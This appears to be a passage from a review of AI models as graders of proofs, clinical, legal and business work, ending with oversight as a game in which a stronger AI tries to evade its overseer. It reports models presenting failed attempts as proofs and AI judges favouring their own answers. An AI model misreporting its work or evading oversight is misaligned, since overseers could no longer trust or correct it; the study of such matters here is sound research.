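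Two experts graded the solutions, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.76. They gave the same mark to 58% of the solutions and were within one point on 85%. Every AI model had a kappa below 0.70, even with the reference solution and marking scheme, and when the researchers took the most common of 16 marks. Without those aids, no model had a kappa above 0.53.

Forty-eight solutions are too few to establish the experts' lead over the best AI graders that had the aids. If we treat kappa roughly as a correlation, the 95% interval around the experts' 0.76 runs from about 0.61 to 0.86, which includes the 0.66 that DeepSeek-V4-Flash reached with one of the prompts. The real uncertainty is larger, because solutions to the same problem resemble one another. The experts' figure looks solid, since experts who graded another 50 solutions, with errors planted by an AI model, had a kappa of 0.78. The experts'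 lead over AI graders without aids is more convincing.

The planted errors make it difficult to apply the result to real AI proofs. Each flawed solution is a correct one with local errors added, so a grader who has the reference solution can compare the two, which should be easier than marking an unfamiliar approach. But the correct text around an error may make it harder to spot. The researchers also chose errors to match lines of the marking scheme, so the scheme fits these solutions better than it would fit most others. Some of the models, such as Gemini 3 Pro, were also well behind the best available by October.

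The contrast with the Open Proof Corpus mostly reflects the difference between judging a proof correct or incorrect and giving it a mark. Mahdavi and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro mark AI-written olympiad solutions in one pass. Its kappa with human graders was only 0.43 on one set and 0.36 on another. It gave weak and half-finished solutions too many points but recognised nearly complete ones fairly well, so it would have done much better at separating correct solutions from incorrect ones. To give fair partial credit, a grader has to estimate how far an unfinished argument is from a proof, which is difficult if the grader can't finish the argument either.

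A better grading procedure can close part of the gap. Ospanov and colleagues had a model write a defence of each of the eight possible marks and then score the defences repeatedly, scoring the promising ones more often. This raised Gemini 3 Pro's kappa from about 0.46 to 0.63 and cut its average overmarking from 1.3 points to 0.3. It did not change DeepSeek-V4-Flash's kappa, which was already 0.66. The procedure also needs a reference solution, so graders can't use it on unsolved problems.

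### Small models, juries and the wording of rubrics

Grading a contest proof does not require the largest models. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (April 2026), Naik, Shabadi and colleagues tested two leading models and four smaller open ones on three sets of olympiad proofs that experts had graded. Balanced accuracy, which gives correct and flawed proofs equal weight, ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The smaller models were up to 25 points less consistent when they judged the same proof again.

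The small models' main weakness was accepting flawed proofs. On average, they accepted flawed proofs at a rate 13.3 percentage points higher than the leading models did, while the two groups' rejection rates for correct proofs differed by only 1.1 points. Sometimes a small model repeated a faulty step and approved it, and sometimes it supplied a missing argument itself and gave the proof credit for it.

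Naik and colleagues used an AI agent to search for prompts that would prevent these mistakes. Using 12 specialised prompts, one small model found 137 of 140 errors, while the best single prompt found 108. One of the more successful prompts told the model to repair the proof, then reject it if the repair was substantial. Some of these prompts also rejected up to 37% of correct proofs, so the researchers built a more lenient method that combines 12 judgments and accepts a proof if at least eight are favourable. It raised Qwen3.5-35B from 75.5% to 85.2% on one set, about the level of the leading models. This narrows the gap between cheap and expensive AI judges, but the study had no separate human graders to compare with either.

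More direct evidence comes from MathArena, a platform that tests AI models on mathematics. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes how MathArena graded AI solutions to the 2026 USAMO with a jury of three models. If the jurors' marks were close, the lowest counted, because in the researchers' experience AI judges are "overly generous". Otherwise, the jurors read one another's assessments and marked again, and the lowest new mark counted. The researchers then reviewed every solution. The table shows the share of available points that three models' proofs received.

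| Marks from | Claude Opus 4.6's proofs | Gemini 3.1 Pro's proofs | GPT-5.4's proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jury, after human review | 47.0% | 74.4% | 95.2% |
| Jury | 46.4% | 73.8% | 95.2% |
| GPT-5.4 alone | 47.0% | 74.4% | 95.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 alone | 58.9% | 80.4% | 95.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro alone | 66.1% | 85.7% | 95.2% |

Gemini gave its own proofs 11 points too many and Claude's 19 too many, so favouring its own work can't fully explain the inflated marks. Nearly all of GPT-5.4's proofs were good, which left little room to overmark them. GPT-5.4 alone graded as accurately as the jury. Taking the jury's lowest mark catches an error only if at least one of the three jurors notices it.

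The human reviewers could read the jurors' explanations, so their marks are not an independent check. On the two geometry problems, where many solutions ran to pages of algebra, the reviewers assumed that the jury had found every relevant fault. They could easily have missed an error that all three models missed. The table therefore shows that people who saw the jury's reasons rarely changed its marks, but not that they would have given the same marks unaided.

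Many of the disagreements between the jury and the reviewers came from the wording of the rubrics, the detailed marking schemes for each problem. Gemini 3.1 Pro drafted the rubrics from several reference solutions, but some drafts excluded small variations of valid methods, and the researchers had to rewrite most of them. Even then, minor wording problems often misled the AI judges. Naik and colleagues found that models were similarly sensitive to instructions. A prompt that required strict step-by-step grading made the models reject many correct proofs and cut GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy by 27 points. As with reference answers, experts may therefore improve grading more by spending an hour on the rubric than by marking a few solutions by hand.

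### Research-level proofs

AI judges find a smaller share of the errors in research papers than in contest proofs. Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, tested GPT-5.4 mini on both. In eight attempts per proof, it found about 90% of the faulty steps in contest proofs. The research test used 100 papers whose authors had later announced a correction, with 109 known errors in total. In eight attempts, the model found only about 60% of these. Research papers are longer and use more specialised results, and the two tests counted errors differently, so only part of the drop comes from harder mathematics.

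The researchers compared direct prompting with a method that divides a proof into blocks. A model rewrites the proof so that each block states its own assumptions, conclusion and argument. The model then checks each block separately, and a final step decides which objections are serious. On the research papers, the block method found more of the known errors than direct prompting did, with fewer false alarms.

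Another test used proofs from First Proof, a project in which mathematicians contribute problems from their own research and referee the AI solutions. On 16 of these proofs, GPT-5.5 found 54% of the referees' 24 objections with direct prompting and 66% with the block method. About a quarter of its objections matched nothing the referees had raised. Repeating the check raised the block method's share to 71% but barely helped direct prompting, which kept missing the same errors.

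Neither set of research proofs allows a fair comparison of AI with people, because of how the errors were identified. The 109 errors in the 100 papers all escaped the writers' notice before posting, so an AI that finds 60% of them looks impressive. On First Proof, the referees' objections are the reference labels, so the referees score 100% by definition. The researchers also removed one AI system whose proofs were full of errors, and kept only solutions that all the referees rated essentially flawless or all rated in need of major revision. The remaining 16 of the original 39 solutions exclude the cases that divided the experts, which would have shown the most about the limits of human judgment.

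*Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (Sun, June 2026) tested a stricter checker, an AI agent, on 21 AI-written proofs of First Proof problems. Experts had found 11 of the proofs valid and 10 flawed. The checker splits a proof into small steps and writes out each one in more detail. For every step, it lists what comes from the proof itself, what comes from outside literature and what is routine. It accepts the proof only if it can verify every step, and it re-examines any step it suspects is flawed before rejecting the proof. The table gives averages over three trials, and a rejection counted only if the checker identified a step that was actually wrong.

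| Method | Valid proofs accepted (of 11) | Flawed proofs rejected (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, whole proof | 8.3 | 7.7 |
| Codex 5.4, whole proof | 7.3 | 8 |
| Codex 5.4, one sentence at a time | 9 | 9 |
| Step-level agent | 8 | 10 |

All three simpler methods accepted the same flawed proof, and only the agent rejected it. The proof applied a rule about the Euler characteristic, a number that describes the shape of a space, to infinite spaces for which the rule can fail. Its wording was confident, and it used technical language correctly. The agent had to find a source for the rule or prove it, and could do neither.

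The agent's own failures were three valid proofs that it rejected. One concerned a group that specialists assume is linear, meaning that matrices can represent it. The general definition doesn't guarantee this, so the agent could not complete the step that relied on it. The other two proofs depended on a convention that certain matrices have no zeros on the diagonal. An expert in the right field would know these conventions, so such proofs are good candidates for human review.

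The agent got 18 of the 21 proofs right, the same as the model that read one sentence at a time. It caught one more flawed proof but rejected one more valid one, which is an improvement only if accepting a false theorem is worse than having to recheck a true one. Sun found that Gemini 3.1 Pro got all 21 right when asked simply to find flaws or significant gaps. He suspects the model had learned from public discussion of these problems. That risk affects any test built from published proofs, including his own.

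### Models that admit failure

Graders would have less to do if models did not present failed attempts as proofs. In the Open Proof Corpus of 2025, models admitted that they could not solve the problem in only 114 of more than 1,700 wrong solutions. MathArena now tests for this behaviour with BrokenArXiv, in which models must try to prove false statements based on recent research papers. Since any claimed proof must be wrong, the AI judge only has to recognise whether the model claims to have one. The judge agreed with a human annotator on 95 of 100 responses, and a review found that the human was wrong in three of the five disagreements.

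GPT-6 Astra never claimed a proof in its 168 responses on the August 2026 edition. It identified the statement as false in 77 and said that it could not prove it in the other 91. A claimed proof from such a model is better evidence than one from a model that always claims success. But the test covers only false statements, so it doesn't measure how often the model gives a flawed proof of a true statement.

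### What a proof checker settles

A proof assistant such as Lean checks proofs without relying on anyone's reading of the steps. A person or an AI model writes the theorem and its proof as code, and Lean accepts the proof only if each step follows by fixed logical rules from the axioms and from results it has already checked. Unlike a human or AI judge, Lean does not become less accurate as proofs get longer or harder.

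The hard part is writing the code. In 2025 the best specialised model for formal proofs solved fewer than 19% of a set of Putnam problems, while Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 83% in ordinary language. Models have since improved a great deal. In another MathArena test, in September 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 produced valid Lean proofs for 47% of 53 theorems from recent research papers. A reviewer had kept only theorems whose proofs seemed feasible to write in Lean, and without that selection models scored near zero.

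Lean checks that the code proves the formal statement, but people still have to judge whether that statement matches what the mathematician meant. Suppose someone wants to prove Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but the code mistakenly defines a prime as 2 or any odd number. The formal statement is then trivial, because every even number above 2 is 1 plus another odd number, and Lean will accept the proof. Lean will also accept a proof of any conclusion if the assumptions contradict each other.

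Checking the statement is usually much less work than checking the proof, because a statement of a few lines can have a proof of a hundred pages. The reader must also check any new definitions in the statement and know what specialists take for granted. For example, Sun's agent failed because of a convention that the group is linear, which a formal version of that theorem must state explicitly. For its Lean test, MathArena has an author experienced in Lean compare each formal statement with the claim in the paper. A separate program checks that the tested model has not changed the statement's meaning.

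### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts in which an unreleased model presented solutions or progress on 372 mathematical problems. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the company withdrew three of them within a day because of errors. Actu Alt Plus' *OpenAI retire 3 manuscrits de maths produits par IA* (2026) reports that it also corrected 14 in the first 24 hours. These numbers are a minimum, because few people can have read many of the manuscripts closely by then. Such early counts depend more on how fast people read than on the share of manuscripts with errors.

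According to *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena Project, 2026), about 45% of the 722 AI math manuscripts OpenAI released came with computer-checkable proof code. Readers of these roughly 325 manuscripts can concentrate on whether the formal statement matches the claim and whether the code covers the main theorem or only part of the argument. For the other 400 or so, someone has to check the proof itself. OpenAI warns in its notes that results without formal proofs may contain errors (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors*).

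Checking those 400 manuscripts without code by hand would take far longer than producing them. OpenAI estimates that each result took about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro use. If two referees spent three days each on every manuscript, that would take 2,400 days of work, or about 11 working years for one person. AI graders could speed this up by flagging suspicious steps for referees. But if they find only about two-thirds of the errors, as on First Proof, a manuscript in which they find no errors still needs a human reader or a formal proof.

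People also have to decide whether a result matters. Lean accepts a correct proof of a minor special case just as it accepts a full solution, and it cannot check whether a theorem is new, how large the "progress" on a problem is, or whether the method will be useful elsewhere. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI maths release* that mathematicians advising OpenAI called the release "the beginning, not the completion". Specialists can disagree about a theorem's importance even when nobody doubts its proof, and there is no answer key to settle the disagreement.

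## Medicine, law and management: expert judgment without an answer key

A physician's question about treating an infected wound may have several acceptable answers, and no proof checker can determine which is best. Researchers usually use expert opinion as the reference label for such tasks, so every disagreement counts as the AI judge's mistake and the AI cannot score higher than the experts. To test whether people judge professional work better than AI does, we have to separate the experts' knowledge from the advantage of setting the standard.

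### Specialists and AI judges on the same clinical answers

In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) had 149 practising US physicians judge answers to 620 questions that other physicians had asked OpenEvidence, an AI tool for clinicians. The answers came from OpenEvidence, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8. Each physician compared pairs of answers to questions in their own specialty, without knowing which system had written them. The criteria were accuracy, clinical usefulness, quality of sources, ease of verification and completeness.

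OpenEvidence ranked first on all five criteria and GPT-5.5 ranked last. On accuracy, OpenEvidence's wins exceeded its losses by 25 percentage points, Claude and Gemini each won about as often as they lost, and GPT-5.5's losses exceeded its wins by 21 points.

The three general-purpose models then judged the same pairs. Feng and colleagues compared each judge's ranking of the four systems with the physicians' ranking, using Kendall's tau:

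$$\tau = \frac{C-D}{C+D}$$

Here $C$ is the number of pairs of systems that both rankings put in the same order, and $D$ is the number they put in opposite orders. Tau is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed rankings. Four systems form six pairs, so the five criteria give 30 pairs. The last column of the table is calculated from the average tau.

| Judge | Average tau | Pairs in the physicians' order (of 30) |
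|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.467 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.267 | 19 |
| All three models combined | −0.067 | 14 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.200 | 12 |

Feng and colleagues report that the AI judges generally agreed with the physicians about the best system but not about the others. However, GPT-5.5 can't have agreed about the best system on every criterion. Half of the 30 pairs include OpenEvidence, so a judge that always ranked it first would have matched the physicians on at least 15 pairs.

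GPT-5.5 strongly preferred its own answers, especially on accuracy and clinical usefulness, but this doesn't fully explain its low score. If it had moved itself from last place to first on every criterion and otherwise kept the physicians' rankings, it would still have matched them on 15 pairs, so it must also have ranked the other systems differently than they did.

These correlations are a coarse test. The physicians' accuracy scores for Claude and Gemini were less than a point apart, but a judge that ranked the two in the opposite order got the whole pair wrong. The AI judges also used minimal reasoning, which probably hurt their results.

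The physicians' own verdicts were noisy. When two physicians compared the same answers, their ratings were within one step of each other on a five-step scale about 75% of the time, compared with 52% for random choices. Their weighted kappa was 0.23 to 0.38 on four criteria, but only 0.09 on ease of verification.

Answer length also seems to have influenced them. GPT-5.5 usually wrote the shorter answer. Its wins minus losses on accuracy came to +2 points when its answer was longer and −23 when it was shorter. Length can't explain OpenEvidence's lead, since OpenEvidence scored +17 on the same measure even when its own answer was shorter.

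OpenEvidence ran the survey and paid the physicians, and only 1.2% of those it contacted completed it. The researchers had no affiliation with the company, and they analysed the results without knowing which system was which. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that Vishwanath, Alyakin and colleagues (2026) reached a different result. In that study, 12 physicians from one institution scored answers one at a time and rated general-purpose models above specialised tools on several criteria. The two panels judged different questions, so both may be right. Still, an AI judge that agreed perfectly with one panel might agree poorly with the other.

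### Judges that prefer their own answers

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) used the same 620 questions to measure self-preference, the tendency of an AI judge to favour its own answers. Eight models answered every question, and each then ranked all eight answers with authorship hidden. For each answer, the researchers took the average rank from the seven other judges and subtracted the rank from the model that wrote it. Because both ranks are for the same answer, writing better answers does not in itself raise a model's self-preference score.

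All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the other models did, by 1.22 places on average. This implies that a typical judge ranked its own answer at about 3.4 out of eight, while the others ranked it at about 4.7. If every judge had always ranked itself first, the gap would have been four places. Revealing the models' names reduced the bias slightly, and removing the scoring criteria did not eliminate it. Detailed rubrics don't eliminate it either, and *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, the bias grows with the length of the answer.

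A judge that can't answer a question may accept a wrong answer whoever wrote it, so apparent self-preference may have little to do with a model recognising its own work. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by replacing a judge's own wrong answers with wrong answers from other models. On the QuALITY reading questions, Llama 4 Scout gave its own wrong answers 35% of its vote on average, only 6.5 points more than it gave other models' wrong answers. When the researchers repeated four earlier studies, errors of this kind accounted for an average of 90% of the apparent self-preference. Most of the models they tested are now old.

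Random errors can't easily explain the result on the clinical questions. If all eight judges were equally unreliable and had no bias, the gaps would average zero, because every judge assigns the same eight ranks. A better explanation is that a model makes the same mistakes when it judges as when it answers. A model that wrongly treats a drug as safe in pregnancy will recommend it and then approve the recommendation, while other judges mark it down. This would distort the evaluation even though the fault lies in the model's medical knowledge.

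The obvious remedy is to use judges that wrote none of the answers. Simply adding judges may not help. In Feng and colleagues' study, each of the three AI panel members judged its own answers as well as the others', and the panel matched the physicians less well than Gemini or Claude did alone.

### Executive decisions

In management, an AI judge agreed with experts more closely than the experts agreed with one another. For *EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026), 47 business professionals wrote 413 questions based on cases from their own work. One question asks for a memo on whether a German grocery chain should expand into Italy. Each question had a checklist of 5 to 10 points. Six models answered, and two experts independently graded each answer using the checklist, a five-part rubric and a ranking. The grading took more than 4,000 hours.

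DeepSeek V4 Pro, which had not written any of the answers, graded them in the same three ways. The table shows Kendall's tau between the resulting rankings.

| Judges compared | Direct ranking | Rubric | Checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two experts | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| AI and one expert | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| AI and the experts' average | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.55 |

Arnal and colleagues dismiss the AI's higher correlations as an artefact of exaggerated scores, but exaggeration can't explain them, because tau depends only on the order of the scores, which stretching doesn't change. On the five-point rubric, the AI gave the best model 4.54 and the worst 2.72, while the experts gave them 4.14 and 3.04. This exaggeration is a fault if a developer needs to know how much better one model is than another. The AI still ranked the six models in the same overall order as the experts.

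More likely, each expert's verdicts reflect a good deal of personal taste. Two experts who graded the same grocery memo gave it 5 and 2 for communication, and 4 and 1 for knowledge of local conditions. If we treat tau as an ordinary correlation and assume the experts' personal tastes are independent, each expert's direct rankings have a correlation of about 0.58 with the view the experts share, and the AI's have a correlation of about 0.81. The shared view could still be wrong, because experts can all be swayed by a confidently written, well-organised memo.

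*EuroExec* also compared the models' answers with human ones. For 33 questions, the people who wrote the questions also wrote answers, and other experts graded these answers without knowing who had written them. The human answers passed 92% of the time, compared with 39% for Claude Fable 5, the best model.

The comparison strongly favoured the experts, who had written the checklists that the graders used. They had also rewritten each question or its checklist, about 30 times on average, until a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, covered no more than 60% of the checklist. This removed questions that AI models answer well, but no similar step removed questions that people find hard. The experts may well give better advice than the models, but the size of this gap is poor evidence of how much better their advice is.

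### Lawyers, rubrics and length

Lawyers' verdicts depend heavily on how researchers ask for them. In *JUDGMENTBENCH*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 51 lawyers judge AI-written work on 30 tasks, such as revising an indemnity clause. Claude Opus 4.6 had been told to write "excellent", "good" and "intermediate" versions of each document, and the researchers used these intended levels as reference labels. The lawyers scored documents against a detailed rubric on some tasks and compared them in pairs on others.

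In paired comparisons, the lawyers chose the document of higher intended quality 66.9% of the time. With rubrics, they did so only 54.2% of the time, barely better than chance, and each evaluation took a median of 4.7 minutes instead of 1.9. The rubric result was weak partly because the two documents received the same points in about three-quarters of comparisons on a single criterion.

Averaging over many lawyers made the gap between paired comparisons and rubric scores much larger. The combined comparisons put the three quality levels in almost the intended order, with an average rank correlation of 0.91. The rubric scores reached only 0.15, because averaging can't correct a rubric that rewards the wrong things.

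However, the document intended to be better was also the longer one in 99.3% of pairs, so always picking the longer document would have beaten nearly any expert. To test the effect of length, the researchers had Claude rewrite the weaker documents so that they were longer than the excellent ones. Twelve of the lawyers then judged 300 of their earlier pairs again with the new versions, and they chose the excellent document 43.7% of the time, down from 70.3%.

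If being longer helps a document as much as being shorter hurts it, length accounts for about two-thirds of the margin by which the lawyers originally beat chance. Favoring longer memos may partly be sound judgment, because a longer memo can cover more issues. The new versions may also have been better in other ways.

The same problem makes it hard to compare lawyers with AI judges. Claude Opus 4.8 chose the intended document in 89% of pairs and GPT-5.4 in 60%. An earlier Claude model wrote the documents, and the two Claude models may have similar standards for "excellent" work, so Claude's score doesn't show that it judges legal work better than the lawyers do.

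The most experienced lawyers, with at least 20 years of practice, chose the intended document only 56% of the time, compared with about 74% for those with seven years or less. They may have been worse judges, or less impressed by length. The difference may also be partly chance, because there were only seven lawyers in the most experienced group.

### Experts who disagree and experts an AI can copy

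Sometimes expert ratings are too inconsistent to serve as a standard. In *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis*, Yao, Sun and colleagues (2026) had two experts rate 21 AI-written research plans for finding genes that predict whether lung cancer patients will respond to immunotherapy. The experts' ratings of overall quality had an intraclass correlation of −0.15. This measure is 1 when raters give identical scores and about 0 when they agree no more than expected by chance.

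The two experts' scores for the same plan differed by an average of 0.67 points on a seven-point scale, which is not a large gap but exceeds the 0.39-point benefit of the software add-on the study was testing. The experts gave similar scores overall but did not agree on which plans were better, perhaps because the plans were of similar quality. An AI judge's agreement with one of these experts would therefore have meant very little, though two experts and 21 plans are too few to show that cancer researchers are generally unable to judge such work.

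Experts on political content agreed with each other much more once they had written standards, and an AI judge could then apply them too. In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026), Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues at the company Forum AI interviewed experts in fields such as journalism and foreign policy about how they assess AI answers to political questions. They turned the experts' reasoning into explicit rules and adjusted an AI judge until it reproduced expert labels on a set of examples. The table gives results on new examples. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines how often a judge is right when it applies a label with the share of items deserving the label that it finds.

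| Judgment | Agreement between two experts (alpha) | AI judge against expert consensus (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Type of source | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| State-controlled outlet or not | 0.69 | 0.97 |
| Neutral answer or not | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Direction of political lean | 0.65 | 0.79 |

The two columns use different measures, so they don't show whether the AI did better than one of the experts would have. The AI did less well at judging the overall quality of an answer's sources. Its scores correlated with the experts' at only 0.37 and were off by an average of 12.8 points out of 100.

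Goldfarb and colleagues also tested two AI agents without expert guidance. For identifying bad sources, their kappas with the experts were 0.03 and 0.30, compared with 0.79 for the calibrated judge. But the agents had to invent their own standards from a short task description, so they were largely guessing at the experts' rules. For example, the experts had decided that the BBC does not count as state-controlled, and that refusing to argue a side when a user asks is a failure of neutrality. A fairer comparison would give an AI model the finished rules without any further calibration.

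In this study, experts were essential for writing the rules but much less important for applying them. Even rules written by experts aren't always enough, as the rubrics in the legal study show.

### Knowledge or the power to set the standard

Experts can have the final say for two different reasons. The first is that the right answer depends partly on what people agree on, as with whether a response is politically neutral. If the public accepts a panel's definition of neutral, an AI judge that departs from it is wrong. The second is that the fact is hard to establish, as with whether a drug is safe in pregnancy. The drug's safety does not depend on what the panel thinks, so an AI judge that disagrees with the panel may be right.

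When expert judgments stand in for the correct answers, a human judge can appear better than an AI judge without being more accurate. Suppose that a panel of physicians and an AI judge each pick the medically better of two answers 70% of the time, with independent errors. They will agree on 58% of pairs. Suppose another physician is also right 70% of the time but shares some of the panel's mistakes because of similar training, and so agrees with the panel on 75% of pairs. Scored by agreement with the panel, the physician leads the AI by 17 percentage points, although the two are equally accurate.

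Scoring an individual expert and the AI against the same other experts at least keeps the experts from winning by definition. The AI judge in *EuroExec* did better than a single expert on this test. Feng and colleagues do not report how well one physician's verdicts predict the other physicians' ranking, so we can't say whether the AI judges did worse than a typical specialist would have. The claim that people judge professional work better therefore fails in the management study and remains unproven in the clinical one.

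We still have good reason to expect real expertise in some of these fields. Goldfarb and colleagues cite the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who concluded in 2009 that expert intuition is reliable when a field has stable patterns and experts get enough feedback to learn them. Physicians often find out whether a treatment worked, while executives see how their chosen strategy turned out but rarely learn what the alternative would have achieved.

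Outcome data could show how much of the experts' lead over AI judges comes from knowledge. Researchers would record the verdicts of experts and an AI judge before the outcomes are known, then look at the cases where they disagree. If the experts' choices lead to better results, the experts know something the AI doesn't. If the results are equal or favour the AI, the experts led only because they had set the standard used to score both.

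In medicine, a cheap first step would be to use the questions in the clinical set that have published answers, such as what size separates a pulmonary nodule from a mass. For treatment advice, researchers would have to randomly assign physicians to see either the answer specialists preferred or the one the AI preferred, then compare how their patients fared. Such a trial would be expensive. If the better advice cut complications from 10% to 8%, it would need about 3,200 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

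Yang and colleagues explain that court results are a poor measure of legal work because a strong brief can lose when the facts favor the other side. Researchers could instead give many judges the same mock case with different briefs and see which briefs persuade them, although persuasive briefs are not always legally sound. In management, experts and AI judges could predict measurable results, such as whether a pilot of new stores will reach its sales target.

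The cancer-research plans would be easier to test. Researchers could carry out each plan and check how well the resulting genes predict treatment response in patients whose data were not used to choose those genes. If the plans that experts rated highest did no better than the rest, the ratings would be a poor guide to scientific value, even if the experts agreed closely.

No outcome would show whether an answer was politically neutral. Researchers could ask readers on opposing sides whether it treated their views fairly, but that would replace the experts' standard with the readers'.

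## Assigning human ratings and overseeing more capable systems

Suppose a hospital wants to know what share of 1,000 answers from an AI system are adequate. It can afford to have people rate 100 of them, while an AI judge can rate all 1,000 for almost nothing. The hospital has to choose which 100 answers to give to people and how to combine the two sets of ratings. Giving people the answers the AI judge is least confident about can improve individual verdicts, as it did in fact-checking, but averaging only those ratings would give a misleading estimate of the overall share.

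### AI ratings for every item, human ratings for a sample

Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, proposes a two-stage design for this problem. An AI judge first rates every item, and people then rate a random sample. The estimate is the average AI rating plus a correction based on how far the human ratings differ from the AI ones:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat y_i \;+\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i\in S}\frac{y_i-\hat y_i}{\pi_i}$$

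Here $\hat y_i$ is the AI rating of item $i$, $y_i$ is the human rating, $S$ is the sample that people rate and $\pi_i$ is the chance that item $i$ was included in $S$. A sampled item with a one-in-ten chance of inclusion represents ten items. Because the developer sets these chances, a poor AI judge makes the estimate noisier but doesn't bias it away from the average rating people would have given.

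The saving depends on $R^2$, the share of the variation in human ratings that the AI ratings predict. Suppose a developer wants the precision of 200 human ratings and $R^2$ is 0.7. With 2,000 AI ratings, 65 human ratings are enough. With 400 AI ratings, Kim's formula gives about 92. Even with unlimited AI ratings, the developer would still need 60 human ratings.

Kim also recommends taking more human ratings where the AI predicts them poorly. In one example, a developer wants the same precision from two groups of 500 items, with an $R^2$ of 0.8 in one and 0.3 in the other. This takes at least 94 human ratings, 33 in the predictable group and 61 in the other. Sampling both groups at the same rate would take about 101. The largest saving Kim reports from unequal rates is 12.9%, so most of the benefit comes from having AI ratings at all.

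### The N×S rule

The standard rule for dividing a fixed number of ratings among groups is Neyman allocation, which the statistician Jerzy Neyman published in 1934. Mozer, Pashley and Miratrix (2026), in *Stratified Sampling for Model-Assisted Estimation with Surrogate Outcomes*, apply it to human checks of AI ratings:

$$n_h = n\,\frac{N_h S_h}{\sum_j N_j S_j}$$

Here $n$ is the total number of human ratings, $n_h$ is the number for group $h$, and $N_h$ is the size of that group. $S_h$ is the residual spread, the standard deviation of the difference between human and AI ratings within the group.

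Suppose 900 of the hospital's answers are routine, with a residual spread of 0.2, and 100 are complicated, with a spread of 0.5. Multiplying each group's size by its spread gives 180 and 50, so 100 human ratings split about 78 to 22. Sampling in proportion to group size would split them 90 to 10. The 78–22 split lowers the standard error of the overall average from 2.34 to 2.16 percentage points.

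The spread measures how unpredictable the AI's errors are, not how large they are. If an AI judge rates every complicated answer exactly 0.3 too low, the spread is zero, and one human rating is enough to correct the whole group. Mozer and colleagues find that dividing items into groups helps mainly by separating items the AI overrates from items it underrates. Oversampling the groups with a large spread tends to add less.

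A developer has to estimate the spread before collecting most of the ratings, and a bad estimate can make the rule worse than proportional sampling. Suppose an overconfident AI judge leads the hospital to assume a spread of 0.1 on routine answers when it is really 0.4. The rule then splits the ratings 64 to 36, which gives a standard error of 4.4 points, compared with 3.9 for a proportional 90–10 split.

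Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, found this problem in real data. As a simple starting point, they recommend grouping items by AI score, sampling each group in proportion to its size, and weighting the human averages by group size. With ten score groups, further correction using the AI scores reduced the mean squared error by only 1–5% in their main tests. Unequal sampling sometimes reduced error more, but increased it where human ratings varied a lot despite confident AI scores.

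They also tried spending part of the budget on a pilot to learn where human ratings varied. A cautious version of this did better than setting sampling quotas from the AI scores alone for 17 of 19 question-answering systems, but in only one of eight comparisons based on human preferences. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) had more success on exam questions, using a small model to predict where a larger one's results would vary. Its approximate N×S rule cut the mean squared error to 83.7% of that from simple random sampling, compared with 91.4% for proportional sampling.

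### Items beyond the rater

All these methods for human evaluation treat the human rating as the truth. Kim acknowledges this and notes that the reliability of human ratings is uncertain in many clinical settings. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) estimate how often an AI judge wrongly accepts or rejects an answer, but they measure those errors against human labels they assume to be correct.

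The assumption does the most harm on items that are too hard for the human rater. Human and AI ratings can differ unpredictably because the AI is wrong or because the person is guessing, and the residual spread is large in both cases. The N×S rule therefore assigns extra human ratings to items that people can't judge.

Suppose only 30 of the hospital's 100 complicated answers are adequate. Its raters accept 80% of the adequate answers and 65% of the others. The second figure is about the rate at which readers in the experiment by Wen and colleagues accepted wrong answers from a model trained with RLHF. The hospital's raters would then accept about 70 of the 100 answers. Collecting more ratings would make the estimate more precise, but it would stay near 70% when the true figure is 30%. If the AI judge had estimated 40%, correcting it with the human ratings would replace a fairly good estimate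 with a bad one.

Across all 1,000 answers, this mistake raises the estimated share of adequate answers by about 4 percentage points, nearly twice the standard error of 2.16 points. The reported margin of error would not include this increase, because the margin covers only random sampling error.

A developer can guard against this by having raters judge a few items with reliable reference labels from each group. If the raters are less accurate than the AI on one group, extra ratings from them will probably make the estimate for that group worse. Where no reliable labels exist, reporting the hard items separately would be more honest than including them in one average.

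### Oversight as a game

The number of answers that a human rater can't judge reliably may grow with each new model release. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate how well oversight works as the gap in ability between overseer and AI grows. They model oversight as a game between an overseer and a stronger AI system that tries to evade it.

Each player has an Elo score, the rating system used in chess. The overseer's chance of winning is

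$$p = \frac{1}{1+10^{(E_A-E_O)/400}}$$

where $E_O$ is the overseer's score at this game and $E_A$ is its opponent's. Equal scores give 50%. An overseer who is 200 points behind wins 24% of the time, and one who is 400 points behind wins 9.1%.

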